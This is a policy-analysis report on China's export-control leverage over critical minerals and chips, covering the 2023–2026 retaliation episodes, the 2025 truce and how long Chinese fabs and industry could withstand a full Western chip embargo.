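China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. When China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, carmakers stopped some production lines, and the United States soon lifted or suspended its newest restrictions on Chinese companies. The United States kept its older limits on AI chips and chipmaking tools and added another in November 2026.

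In 2020, Xi called for other countries to depend more on China, so that anyone who cut off supplies to China would be harmed in return. The harm depends on who needs a Chinese product and how soon they can get it elsewhere.

| What China can withhold | China's position | Who needs it | How quickly buyers can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | About 99% of newly refined metal | Makers of radar, LEDs and power chips | Partly at once, from recycled metal; fully within a few years |
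| Germanium | About 60% of refined metal | Makers of optical fibre and infrared lenses | Partly, from Canada and Belgium |
| Rare earths and magnets | Over 90% of refining and of magnet production | Carmakers, arms makers, toolmakers | Several years, longer for the heavier metals |
| Mature-node chips | Roughly a third of foundry capacity | Carmakers, appliance makers | Months for one part, years for total capacity |
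| Access to its market | Nearly 30% of world chip sales | Foreign chip companies | Depends on demand elsewhere |

AI processors contain little gallium and no rare-earth magnets. Losing either would hurt makers of radars and cars long before it stopped TSMC from making chips for Nvidia.

### Micron and the Chinese market, 2023

China's first major retaliation against an American chip company was to restrict purchases of its products. In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China began a security review of Micron. CSIS interprets the review as a response to the October 2022 controls. In May the regulator announced, without publishing the technical evidence, that Micron's products had failed the review, and it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them.

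Micron said companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong provided about a quarter of its revenue, and that about half of those sales were at risk. Chinese buyers could replace Micron fairly easily, because Samsung and SK Hynix make the same kinds of memory. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron would stop supplying chips for servers in Chinese data centres. By then the AI boom had raised Micron's total revenue to a record.

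Chinese regulators can also block mergers between foreign companies that sell in China. Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli foundry Tower in August 2023 because the regulators had not approved it in time. Despite both cases, Washington tightened its controls that October.

A boycott works only while China needs foreign chips. As Chinese companies replace more of them, the government has fewer purchases left to withdraw.

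### Gallium and germanium, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its controls on lithography machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. Refiners usually extract gallium while processing bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Germanium comes mostly from zinc ores and coal ash. Other countries have these sources too, but few companies there bothered to recover the metals while China sold them cheaply.

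On 3 December 2024, one day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and listed 140 more organisations, China banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. It also said it would not, in principle, permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States, according to 王 (2026), in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*.

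The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that germanium cost almost $5,000 a kilogram, up from just above $1,000 at the start of 2023. But the American economy uses very little gallium or germanium. The U.S. Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on both would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent. That national figure is a poor measure of the effect on defence, where a company that cannot get gallium may be unable to finish a radar.

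Traders also found ways around the ban. According to Reuters, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in the preceding almost three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so a large share of these imports probably came from China.

Gallium was harder to get. Chinese customs data show no shipments of the metal to the United States after June 2023, according to AsiaOne's *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026). American buyers relied more on Canada and Japan, which mostly recycle gallium from scrap. China's exports to the rest of the world also became erratic, falling from more than 15 tonnes in October 2025 to 3 kilograms in April 2026. Shipments to Japan stopped for four months, according to Nurmamat's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month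 suspension* (2026). Such a halt could also affect American companies that buy from Japanese recyclers.

### Rare earths, April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on most countries, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong at high temperatures. The rule applied to buyers in every country. Officials were slow to issue licences, so exports fell sharply even though China had not announced a ban.

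China exported 1,238 tonnes of magnets in May, 74 percent less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan. Several European parts makers also stopped production lines. Carmakers cannot finish a car without these magnets, even though it contains only a few kilograms of them.

Yttrium, another of the seven metals, matters more directly to chipmakers because its compounds protect the inside of etching machines from the plasma they use. In Europe, the price of yttrium oxide rose from about $6 a kilogram at the start of 2025 to about $270 by November, when it cost about $7 in China. Foreign chipmakers therefore paid nearly 40 times as much as their competitors in China.

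Washington retaliated in late May with its brief ban on chip design software and with limits on jet engine parts. Both sides eased their restrictions after talks in London in June, and China's magnet exports more than doubled from May to June.

### China's foreign direct product rule

On 9 October 2025, nine days after the United States published its affiliates rule, China announced a wider set of controls. The most ambitious was *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, in which China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) claimed authority over trade between two other countries, as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes the notice as China's first use of this power in its export control system.

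The notice covers certain magnets, parts that contain them, and the metal targets that fabs use to deposit thin films. A company outside mainland China would need a Chinese licence to export such an item to another country in any of these cases:

- Chinese rare earths on the ministry's list make up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value.
- The company made the item with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making. Trivium China's *China announces its own “foreign direct product rule” for REE-related exports* (2025) explains this condition.
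- The item itself came from China.

Suppose a German company makes a €5,000 motor containing a Chinese magnet and sells it to a Dutch toolmaker. The German company would need a Chinese licence if the listed rare earths in the motor were worth €5 or more, which is 0.1 percent of the motor's value. It would also have to give the toolmaker a declaration that the rule might apply to the finished machine. The usual American threshold for controlled content in foreign goods is 25 percent.

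In principle, the ministry would refuse licences for foreign military users and for subsidiaries at least half-owned by companies on its control lists. It would decide case by case on items used to make processors at 14 nm or below, memory with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials for either, and on items for AI research with potential military uses. Because Taiwan counts as outside the mainland's borders under the notice, TSMC's suppliers would have been among the applicants.

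The rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them in November, so nobody knows how well they would work. Companies could hide or fail to notice such small amounts of rare earths, and Chinese officials would have trouble inspecting factories abroad. But a magnet buyer with no other supplier would have good reason to comply.

China also punished TechInsights, the Canadian firm whose teardowns had identified SMIC's 7 nm processes. On the same day as the other measures, the ministry put the firm on the Unreliable Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' dealings with China, according to Geopolitechs.

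### The 2025 truce as a bargain

Trump responded to the October controls by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi settled the main terms of a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

The United States dropped the threatened tariff, suspended the affiliates rule and port fees for a year, and cut its existing tariffs by 10 percentage points. China suspended its October controls. According to Fortune (2025), the White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and germanium and end its investigations of American chip companies. China also promised to buy American soybeans and act against the trade in fentanyl ingredients.

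The two governments described the mineral terms differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls, but China kept most of its licensing system. Exporters of the seven rare earths restricted in April 2025 still need case-by-case licences, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

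| Chinese control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (2024) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and rules on foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

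*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (Alaska Native News, 2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, who stresses that China has suspended the restrictions aimed at the United States but has not eliminated its export controls. Suspending a ban also doesn't guarantee deliveries. China approved its first gallium shipment to the United States since 2023 only around the time of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. The shipment was less than one tonne, while American companies use roughly 20 tonnes a year.

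### Nexperia and the carmakers

Nexperia makes more than 100 billion simple chips a year, including the transistors and diodes that control a car's lights, windows and brakes. Many cost only a few cents. The company is based in the Netherlands but belongs to China's Wingtech, which the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. The affiliates rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

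On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block decisions by Nexperia's management, because it feared the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production abroad. A Dutch court suspended him. American officials had told the Dutch in June that he would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption from American restrictions.

China responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe but sent them to Dongguan, in southern China, where a plant cut them into chips and packaged them. About 70 percent of its shipments came from that plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Even with control of the company, the Dutch could be unable to supply its customers.

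Within weeks Honda stopped a plant in Mexico and reduced output in the United States and Canada. It later estimated that it had lost about 110,000 vehicles in production and 150 billion yen ($1 billion) in profit. Bosch shortened working hours at a German plant. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers have to test each substitute before using it, which can take months, and most carmakers kept only small stocks.

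TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) reported that the truce included Chinese measures to resume Nexperia's shipments. In November, China exempted chips for civilian use, and on the 19th the Dutch government suspended its order. But the court's measures remained, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. Nexperia's Dutch management had also stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in a dispute over payment.

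The Chinese operation has since found other sources of wafers. *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) describes it as increasingly separate from the European factories. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a competing supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). In November 2026, the court-appointed officials who oversee the company began looking for investors (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*). Car chips are scarce again, but *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (Claims Journal, 2026) attributes the shortage to suppliers diverting capacity to AI data centres.

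The dispute showed that cheap chips can give China more immediate leverage than expensive ones. China probably could not use chips from its own foundries this way as easily, because those foundries need foreign customers to fill their new capacity, and a customer that has lost one supplier for political reasons will look for another outside China. But many buyers would struggle to find out how exposed they are. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2024, about half of American companies did not know whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

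### Draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence for 26 of the 40 and could not export the other 14, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibited technologies include the core of large AI models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The draft also covers methods for designing AI chips with dies placed side by side or stacked.

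The rules would apply when a company installs a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. DeepSeek could therefore keep serving foreign customers. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

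China's commerce ministry calls the revision of its export controls routine and says it targets no particular country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). The ministry also wants to prevent misuse, such as using AI to write and modify malicious software. The draft poses little threat to the United States, since American developers have strong models. It would do more to keep Chinese methods from leaving the country, especially the chip-stacking that Huawei needs.

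### Did retaliation change American policy?

When Washington drops a restriction after China retaliates, the retaliation may not be the reason. Trump rescued ZTE in 2018 without pressure from Chinese mineral controls.

| American restriction | What happened to it | Likely role of Chinese pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for design software, May 2025 | Lifted in July 2025 | Strong: part of a deal that covered rare earths |
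| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | Strong: part of the truce |
| Ban on H20 sales, April 2025 | Lifted in July 2025 | Some: Nvidia also lobbied for this |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Abandoned in May 2025, mostly repealed in November 2026 | Little: American companies and allies objected |
| Presumed refusal of H200 licences | Eased in January 2026 | Unclear |
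| Limits on faster AI chips, HBM and chipmaking tools | Kept | None visible |
| Limits on remote computing power | Added in November 2026 | None visible |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the administration had put the H20 into its trade deal along with the magnets. His account supports the case for Chinese leverage, but he was also defending an unpopular decision to sell chips to China, so he had reason to present it as part of a deal rather than as a concession.

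China won far more from Washington with its rare-earth controls than it had with its controls on gallium and germanium in 2023 and 2024, probably because the rare-earth controls quickly stopped production at factories in several countries. But the restrictions Washington gave up were mostly ones it had introduced only weeks or months earlier, and it did not reopen sales of its best AI chips or the machines that make them.

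In November 2026, days before Trump met Xi, the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' access to AI chips in foreign data centres. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, so domestic politics may have mattered more than any Chinese threat. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led the trade talks with China, so the administration probably did not expect the rule to end the truce.

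Five days after the rule took effect, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, who called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The next day, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

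Chinese pressure may also have stopped some restrictions before they were published. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the administration had told its export control officials to avoid tough measures against China during the trade talks. A comparison of published rules leaves out any restrictions stopped this way, so it probably understates what China gained.

### Will the leverage last?

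Customers try to escape a chokepoint after a supplier exploits it, and CSIS cites Europe's effort to do without Russian gas as an example. Buyers of Chinese minerals have the same incentive. High prices and fear of another cut-off give investors a reason to open mines and refineries that could not compete before.

China may lose its leverage over gallium first. The American company Alcoa and its Japanese partners plan to recover up to 100 tonnes a year at an alumina refinery in Western Australia. That is about a tenth of world supply but five times what American companies use. Producers can add the equipment to a refinery that already processes bauxite, without opening a new mine.

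Magnets will take longer. A supplier has to mine the ore, separate metals that are chemically almost identical, turn them into alloys and make magnets that meet each customer's requirements. Separation alone can take hundreds of stages. China has banned exports of its main refining and magnet-making technologies, so newcomers have to develop their own or find them elsewhere. No company produced dysprosium oxide commercially outside China until May 2025, when the Australian company Lynas began doing so in Malaysia.

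MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year from about 2028. China exported about 58,000 tonnes in 2024, so a year of MP's planned output equals roughly two months of Chinese exports. The Pentagon has guaranteed MP a minimum price for ten years, because Chinese producers could otherwise cut prices until MP closed. The mine's previous owner, Molycorp, expanded after China restricted exports in 2010 and went bankrupt in 2015 when prices fell.

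Japan has been trying the longest to reduce its reliance on Chinese rare earths. It lost Chinese supplies during a territorial dispute in 2010, then invested in Lynas, built up stocks and redesigned products to use less of the metals. More than a decade later, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports had fallen from about 90 to 60 percent.

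## How long could China hold out if it were cut off completely?

If the United States and its allies stopped supplying chips, chipmaking machines and materials, China's data centres could run for years on the accelerators they already have. Its fabs would probably lose output within months, because they use foreign materials every day and need foreign parts for repairs. Some car and electronics factories could run short of particular chips within weeks. Public information isn't enough to work out exact dates, because neither the Chinese government nor Chinese companies publish full figures for their stockpiles.

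A complete cut-off would probably come in steps, and Washington has already partly carried out the first three. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume all the main supplier countries enforce each measure.

| Step | What stops in China | When shortages begin | What China can use instead | What the other side loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign AI chips or rented computing | Much of the growth in computing power | Months; at once for rented computing | Installed chips, Chinese accelerators | Rental income in Southeast Asia, the rest of Nvidia's sales |
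| No new chipmaking machines | Expansion of advanced fabs | One to three years | Machines not yet installed, Chinese tools | About a fifth of ASML's revenue, more for some toolmakers |
| No servicing, spare parts or software updates | Reliable output from foreign machines | Weeks to months | Spare parts, local engineers, dismantled machines | Steady service income |
| No materials | Lines that need foreign photoresist or wafers | Months | Stocks, Chinese gases and simpler materials | Sales by Japanese materials makers |
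| No foreign chips of any kind | Assembly of cars, phones, computers and servers | Weeks to months | Stocks, Chinese mature-node chips | Nearly 30% of world chip sales, goods assembled in China |
| War over Taiwan | All of the above, plus much shipping and finance | At once | Whatever is already in the country | Most of the world's advanced chips |

### AI chips and new machines

A data centre keeps working after its supplier stops selling to it, but some of its accelerators fail over time. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports about 200 faults in accelerators or their memory over 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100s. At that rate, about 8 percent of the chips would develop a fault each year. Even if no faults could be repaired, two-thirds of the chips would still work after five years (0.92⁵ = 0.66), and in practice a restart fixes some faults. Chinese AI developers would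 therefore keep most of their computing power, while foreign competitors continued to buy faster chips.

A ban on new machines would also take time to hurt, because fabs would keep the machines they had, including some bought in 2023 and 2024 and installed later. But advanced fabs could expand very little, because China has few domestically made immersion scanners and is still testing them.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, covers "all deep ultraviolet immersion photolithography machines", according to van Gerven's *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026). Washington could impose the limits alone if allies did not adopt them. The Trump administration was also preparing to press the Netherlands directly for a near-total ban, according to a Dutch report cited in TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and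 Servicing* (2026).

The toolmakers would lose much more than Nvidia, which has already left China out of its forecasts. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, IO+ reports, and the bill could also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron in Japan. AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV* cites a Bank of America estimate that a ban on immersion machines and related services would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating profit by slightly more. The American toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research each made roughly a third of their sales in China in fiscal 2025.

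These losses give allied governments a reason to resist. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It might well decide differently in a war, but in a milder crisis one reluctant supplier country could keep many Chinese fabs running.

### Why servicing may matter more than new machines

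A ban on servicing can reduce what China already produces, while a ban on new machines limits how much it can add. Suppose a fab has 20 scanners, of which 18 are usually working. If repairs take longer and only 15 are working, the fab's lithography capacity falls by a sixth.

Lithography, etching and deposition machines need regular calibration, replacement parts, software updates and visits from specialist engineers. TrendForce thinks that restricting this support could have a more lasting effect than a ban on new equipment. Chinese fabs can stock spare parts or hire third-party repair companies, but these may struggle to replace precision components and the toolmaker's own software.

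Lithography scanners would be hard to keep running without foreign parts. The laser in a DUV scanner has a discharge chamber that wears out with use, and nearly all such lasers come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. The lenses come from Zeiss. A fab can dismantle one scanner to repair others, but it loses the use of the one it dismantles.

China would lose production of advanced chips before mature ones, because multiple patterning leaves little room for alignment errors. If a scanner's alignment drifted, the fab could still use it to make mature chips.

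Lithography machines last a long time when they are well maintained. ASML says about 95 percent of those it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. That record depended on parts and service from ASML, so it doesn't show how long a machine would last without them.

The Dutch government still lets ASML service machines in China that U.S. rules would bar an American company from servicing. That makes ASML's engineers especially valuable to Chinese fabs. The MATCH Act would restrict their work, which could hurt SMIC more than losing next year's deliveries.

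### What happened when engineers left

Two Chinese chipmakers have already lost their American engineers, with very different results. Fujian Jinhua was still starting up its first fab when its American engineers left in late 2018. Its Taiwanese partner, UMC, also suspended their joint work. In January 2019, the Financial Times reported that Jinhua would halt production that March, less than five months after the United States put it on the Entity List.

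YMTC already had working fabs when the October 2022 export controls took effect. The Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and Lam Research had stopped supporting machines already installed there and installing new ones. YMTC delayed its expansion and cut jobs, but it kept making chips and later raised its share of the world market.

The difference probably comes mostly from timing. Toolmakers' engineers install each machine in a new fab and help tune hundreds of production steps. In a fab that already works, local staff have learned much of this and mainly need help with faults. A sudden cut-off would therefore stop China's unfinished fabs sooner than its finished ones.

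YMTC still had foreign help, so its survival does not show that a Chinese fab could manage without any. ASML told its American employees in October 2022 to stop serving customers in China, but its other employees continued to serve them. Japanese companies still sold YMTC materials and parts. In a complete embargo, the fab would lose all of these suppliers at once.

SMIC's 2025 results suggest how easily a working fab can be disrupted. The company forecast that its second-quarter revenue would fall 4 to 6 percent, partly because an unexpected problem during annual maintenance had reduced its yield. SMIC did not blame export controls. If routine maintenance can go wrong in a well-supplied fab, it would probably go wrong more often if engineers had to improvise parts.

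### Which input runs out first?

A fab's output depends on its scarcest input, as the input that runs out will stop the line however much the fab has of the others. For each input, one can add the stock to what Chinese suppliers will deliver in a year, then divide by the amount each wafer needs:

wafers possible = (stock + domestic supply) ÷ use per wafer

A hypothetical advanced fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year, and loses all foreign supplies on 1 January. The numbers below are illustrative.

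| Input | Use per wafer | Stock | Domestic supply in a year | Wafers possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers, including tests | 1.1 | 30,000 | 108,000 | 125,000 |
| Speciality gases | 2 units | 20,000 units | 300,000 units | 160,000 |
| Photoresist for 193 nm light | 0.05 litres | 2,000 litres | 1,200 litres | 64,000 |
| Sets of scanner parts | 1 per 5,000 wafers | 12 sets | 3 sets | 75,000 |

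Photoresist limits the fab to 64,000 wafers over the year, a little over half its normal output. The fab can run at full speed until the end of May, using 500 litres of photoresist a month, of which 100 come from Chinese suppliers and 400 from its stock. From June the stock is gone, and the 100 litres from suppliers are enough for only 2,000 wafers a month.

If the fab doubled its supply of photoresist, it would have enough for 128,000 wafers, but a shortage of scanner parts would limit its output to 75,000.

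Photoresist usually keeps for only six to twelve months, even in cold storage, so a fab cannot stockpile five years' supply. It can store machine parts and blank wafers for much longer.

A real fab would adapt in ways this example leaves out. It could save its Japanese photoresist for the finest layers, use Chinese resist for the rest and accept a lower yield. The government could also put AI accelerators ahead of phone processors, which might leave phone buyers without new Chinese chips. At the 35 percent yield assumed earlier for the Ascend 950, each wafer provides 25 accelerators, so 2,000 wafers a month would be enough for 600,000 a year. The accelerators would still need memory, and memory fabs would have shortages of their own.

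### A ban on every foreign chip

China still imports far more chips than it exports, although its exports are growing faster. In the first three months of 2026, it imported chips worth $128.2 billion and exported $72.6 billion worth, according to the University of International Business and Economics' *中国芯片产品贸易月度监测报告* (2026). Imports rose 45 percent from a year earlier and exports rose 77 percent.

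| Period | Chip imports | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2025 | $229.1 billion | $108.6 billion |
| All of 2025 | – | $201.9 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $128.2 billion | $72.6 billion |
| January to July 2026 | – | $216.0 billion |
| October 2026 | – | $39.6 billion |

China therefore exported more in the first seven months of 2026 than in all of 2025, based on the 2025 total in The Star's *As China’s US exports plunge in 2025, Beijing banks on diversification* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *中国10月集成电路出口395.94亿美元 同比增长137.1%* (2026) reports that chip exports in October were 137 percent higher than a year earlier. Xinhua's *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace on stellar imports* (2026) reports growth of 102 percent for the first ten months.

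China's chip exports have grown mostly because prices rose, so the growth does not mean that China could now live without imports. *同比大涨35.2%！10月出口继续高位运行，集成电路、自动数据处理设备等产品出口金额翻倍* (张, 2026) cites an estimate that export prices for chips rose by 143 percent in the year to October. The value of those exports rose by 137 percent, so if the estimate is right, the quantity fell by about 2 percent (2.37 ÷ 2.43 = 0.98). Memory made up about two-thirds of the value of chip exports in March, while exports of processors fell. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of China's memory at plants in Xi'an and Wuxi that depend on foreign machines and materials.

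Many imported chips leave China again inside other products. Gao Shiwang, a spokesperson for China's association of machinery and electronics exporters, told 张 that the rise in chip imports mainly reflects the export boom rather than a general increase in demand at home. In 2019, factories in China assembled devices containing 35 percent of the world's chips, but users in China bought devices containing only 24 percent, according to American industry data cited by CSIS. Nearly a third of the chips in Chinese-assembled devices therefore went to users elsewhere.

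An embargo would remove much of that foreign demand along with the chips. China would need fewer chips to keep its own economy going than it now imports, but it would lose the factory jobs that depend on exports. Foreign customers would also lose their supply of Chinese-made phones and computers. Apple still has most of its iPhones assembled in China.

CSIS describes the loss of all foreign chips and chip technology as "economically apocalyptic" for China, noting that the country spent more than $350 billion on imported chips in 2020, more than it spent on imported oil. This is an expert's judgement without an economic model behind it, but carmakers' experience supports the general point. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that a chip shortage reduced world car production by 7.7 million vehicles in 2021, even though suppliers were still delivering most of the chips carmakers ordered.

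Stockpiles would delay the damage for some companies. Huawei spent 167 billion yuan (about $23 billion) on reserves of chips, components and materials in 2019, 73 percent more than the year before. Nikkei Asia reported in 2020 that Huawei had up to two years' supply of some American chips for its network equipment. Although Huawei had a year's warning, plenty of cash and suppliers who were still free to sell to it, its phone business shrank once its stock of TSMC processors began to run down. A small company that makes pumps or medical scanners will probably have only weeks of supply.

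### War over Taiwan

CSIS expects a full chip embargo if China invades Taiwan, and considers one plausible if China only blockades it. In either case, Taiwan's chips would probably stop reaching most buyers, including those in the United States.

China buys more of its chips from Taiwan than from anywhere else, a little over a third in 2021 according to Chinese customs data. The Foreign Policy Research Institute puts the share at 60 percent, which looks too high. That figure is close to the share of Taiwan's chip exports that went to mainland China and Hong Kong, so someone may have confused the two.

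China could not count on capturing TSMC's fabs in working order, and it would have the same trouble servicing their machines as it would with its own. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the fabs "not operable" because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely. Its sources added that the machines would soon stop working without ASML's spare parts.

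Bloomberg Economics (2024) modelled the cost to each side of the first year of a war that drew in the United States, and of a blockade without a war. Both scenarios include the loss of Taiwan's chips, disruption to shipping and trade, and turmoil in financial markets.

| Loss of output in the first year | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.2% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |
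| World | 10.2% | 5% |

China loses more than twice as much as the United States in both cases. But a government that had decided to fight might accept those losses, especially if it expected American voters to tolerate less hardship than its own citizens. The percentages depend heavily on which countries are assumed to join the sanctions.

Other studies estimate the trade at risk instead of the final loss. The Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022) estimates that a blockade would endanger more than $2 trillion of economic activity, even before sanctions. Companies that use Taiwan's chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion of revenue a year. In *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis* (2023), Rhodium and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, conclude that the broadest G7 sanctions on China's banks would put at least $3 trillion in trade and financial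 flows at risk. They doubt G7 governments would go that far without a war.

War games look at the fighting more than the economy. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, CSIS, 2023) reports the results of 24 runs of a game simulating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The games covered about three or four weeks of fighting. In a war that short, the missiles and ships China had already built would matter far more than whether its fabs could get photoresist.

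A blockade of Taiwan could last long enough for supplies to matter, but Taiwan might run short before China did. For *Lights Out?* (2025), CSIS ran 26 war games in which players tried to enforce or break a blockade. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and its natural gas would last about ten days if no ships got through. TSMC's fabs use a large share of the island's electricity, so the rest of the world could lose their output within weeks. China's fabs would still be working through their stocks then.

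These studies show that both sides would suffer badly, and that China's economy would probably suffer more than America's. They do not estimate how many months China's fabs could run, which depends on stockpiles whose size only the Chinese know.

### What Russia's experience shows

Russia gives the best recent evidence of how a large country copes with a chip embargo. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and more than 30 partners restricted sales of chips and many other goods. TSMC also stopped making processors for Russian designers, and Russia's own foundries had no process newer than about 65 nm.

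The civilian economy suffered first. Russian car production fell by about two-thirds in 2022, and AvtoVAZ began selling Ladas without airbags or anti-lock brakes because it could not get the parts. A lack of chips only partly explains the drop in production, because foreign carmakers also closed their plants.

Russia's weapons production recovered. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that the country's imports of battlefield goods were only 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Traders bought Western chips in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates and sent them on to Russia. American officials said in April 2024 that about 90 percent of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023 had come from China.

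Russia paid heavily for this help. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese suppliers raised their prices for export-controlled goods by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for buyers in other countries. A leaky embargo can still make its target poorer, though this one did not disarm Russia.

CSIS thinks the controls would have been "apocalyptic" for Russia too if China had not filled the gap. China would have no such partner. Before the war, Russia bought less than 0.1 percent of the world's chips, according to the American chip industry's trade association, while China buys nearly 30 percent, so a smuggling operation large enough to supply all of Russia's needs would meet about a three-hundredth of China's.

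China, however, starts with far more chipmaking capacity of its own than Russia. It can make most mature chips in quantity, has its own toolmakers and could divert output from consumer goods to more important uses. Its civilian economy would probably suffer a larger shock than Russia's because it uses so many more chips, but its arms factories would be much better protected.

### How many chips does the military need?

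Most weapons need modest numbers of ordinary chips. A Javelin anti-tank missile contains more than 200, President Biden said in 2022. Building 10,000 missiles with 200 chips each would take 2 million chips. If each chip measured 25 mm², a wafer would hold about 2,700, of which about 2,400 would work at a 90 percent yield. The missiles would therefore require fewer than 850 wafers. SMIC could process that many in under two hours at the capacity it reported in late 2025.

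The calculation leaves out the variety of chips needed, which is the main difficulty. A missile uses dozens of different chips, including some that withstand heat or radiation or handle radio signals, and lacking one unusual part can hold up production. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems from the war in Ukraine and found at least 450 different foreign components, most of them from American companies. Many were cheap and widely available.

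A few suitcases of these chips can supply an arms factory for months, so export controls are unlikely to keep them all out. The armed forces can also store the chips for years. China's military probably has better stocks than civilian industry, though it publishes no figures.

AI changes the calculation only for some uses. A drone can recognise targets by running a small, already trained model on a cheap module. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module sold for robots, inside Russia's V2U attack drone. Training a large model takes far more hardware. Meituan used about 50,000 accelerators for LongCat-2.0, and a military that wanted a model of that size would need a comparable cluster or help from a company that had one.

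Public records show the Chinese military buying foreign AI chips in small numbers. In CSET's *Silicon Twist*, Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu (2022) searched the purchasing records of military units and state-owned arms companies for April to November 2020. They found 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, and no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies. Most buyers used Chinese intermediaries that were not on any American control list.

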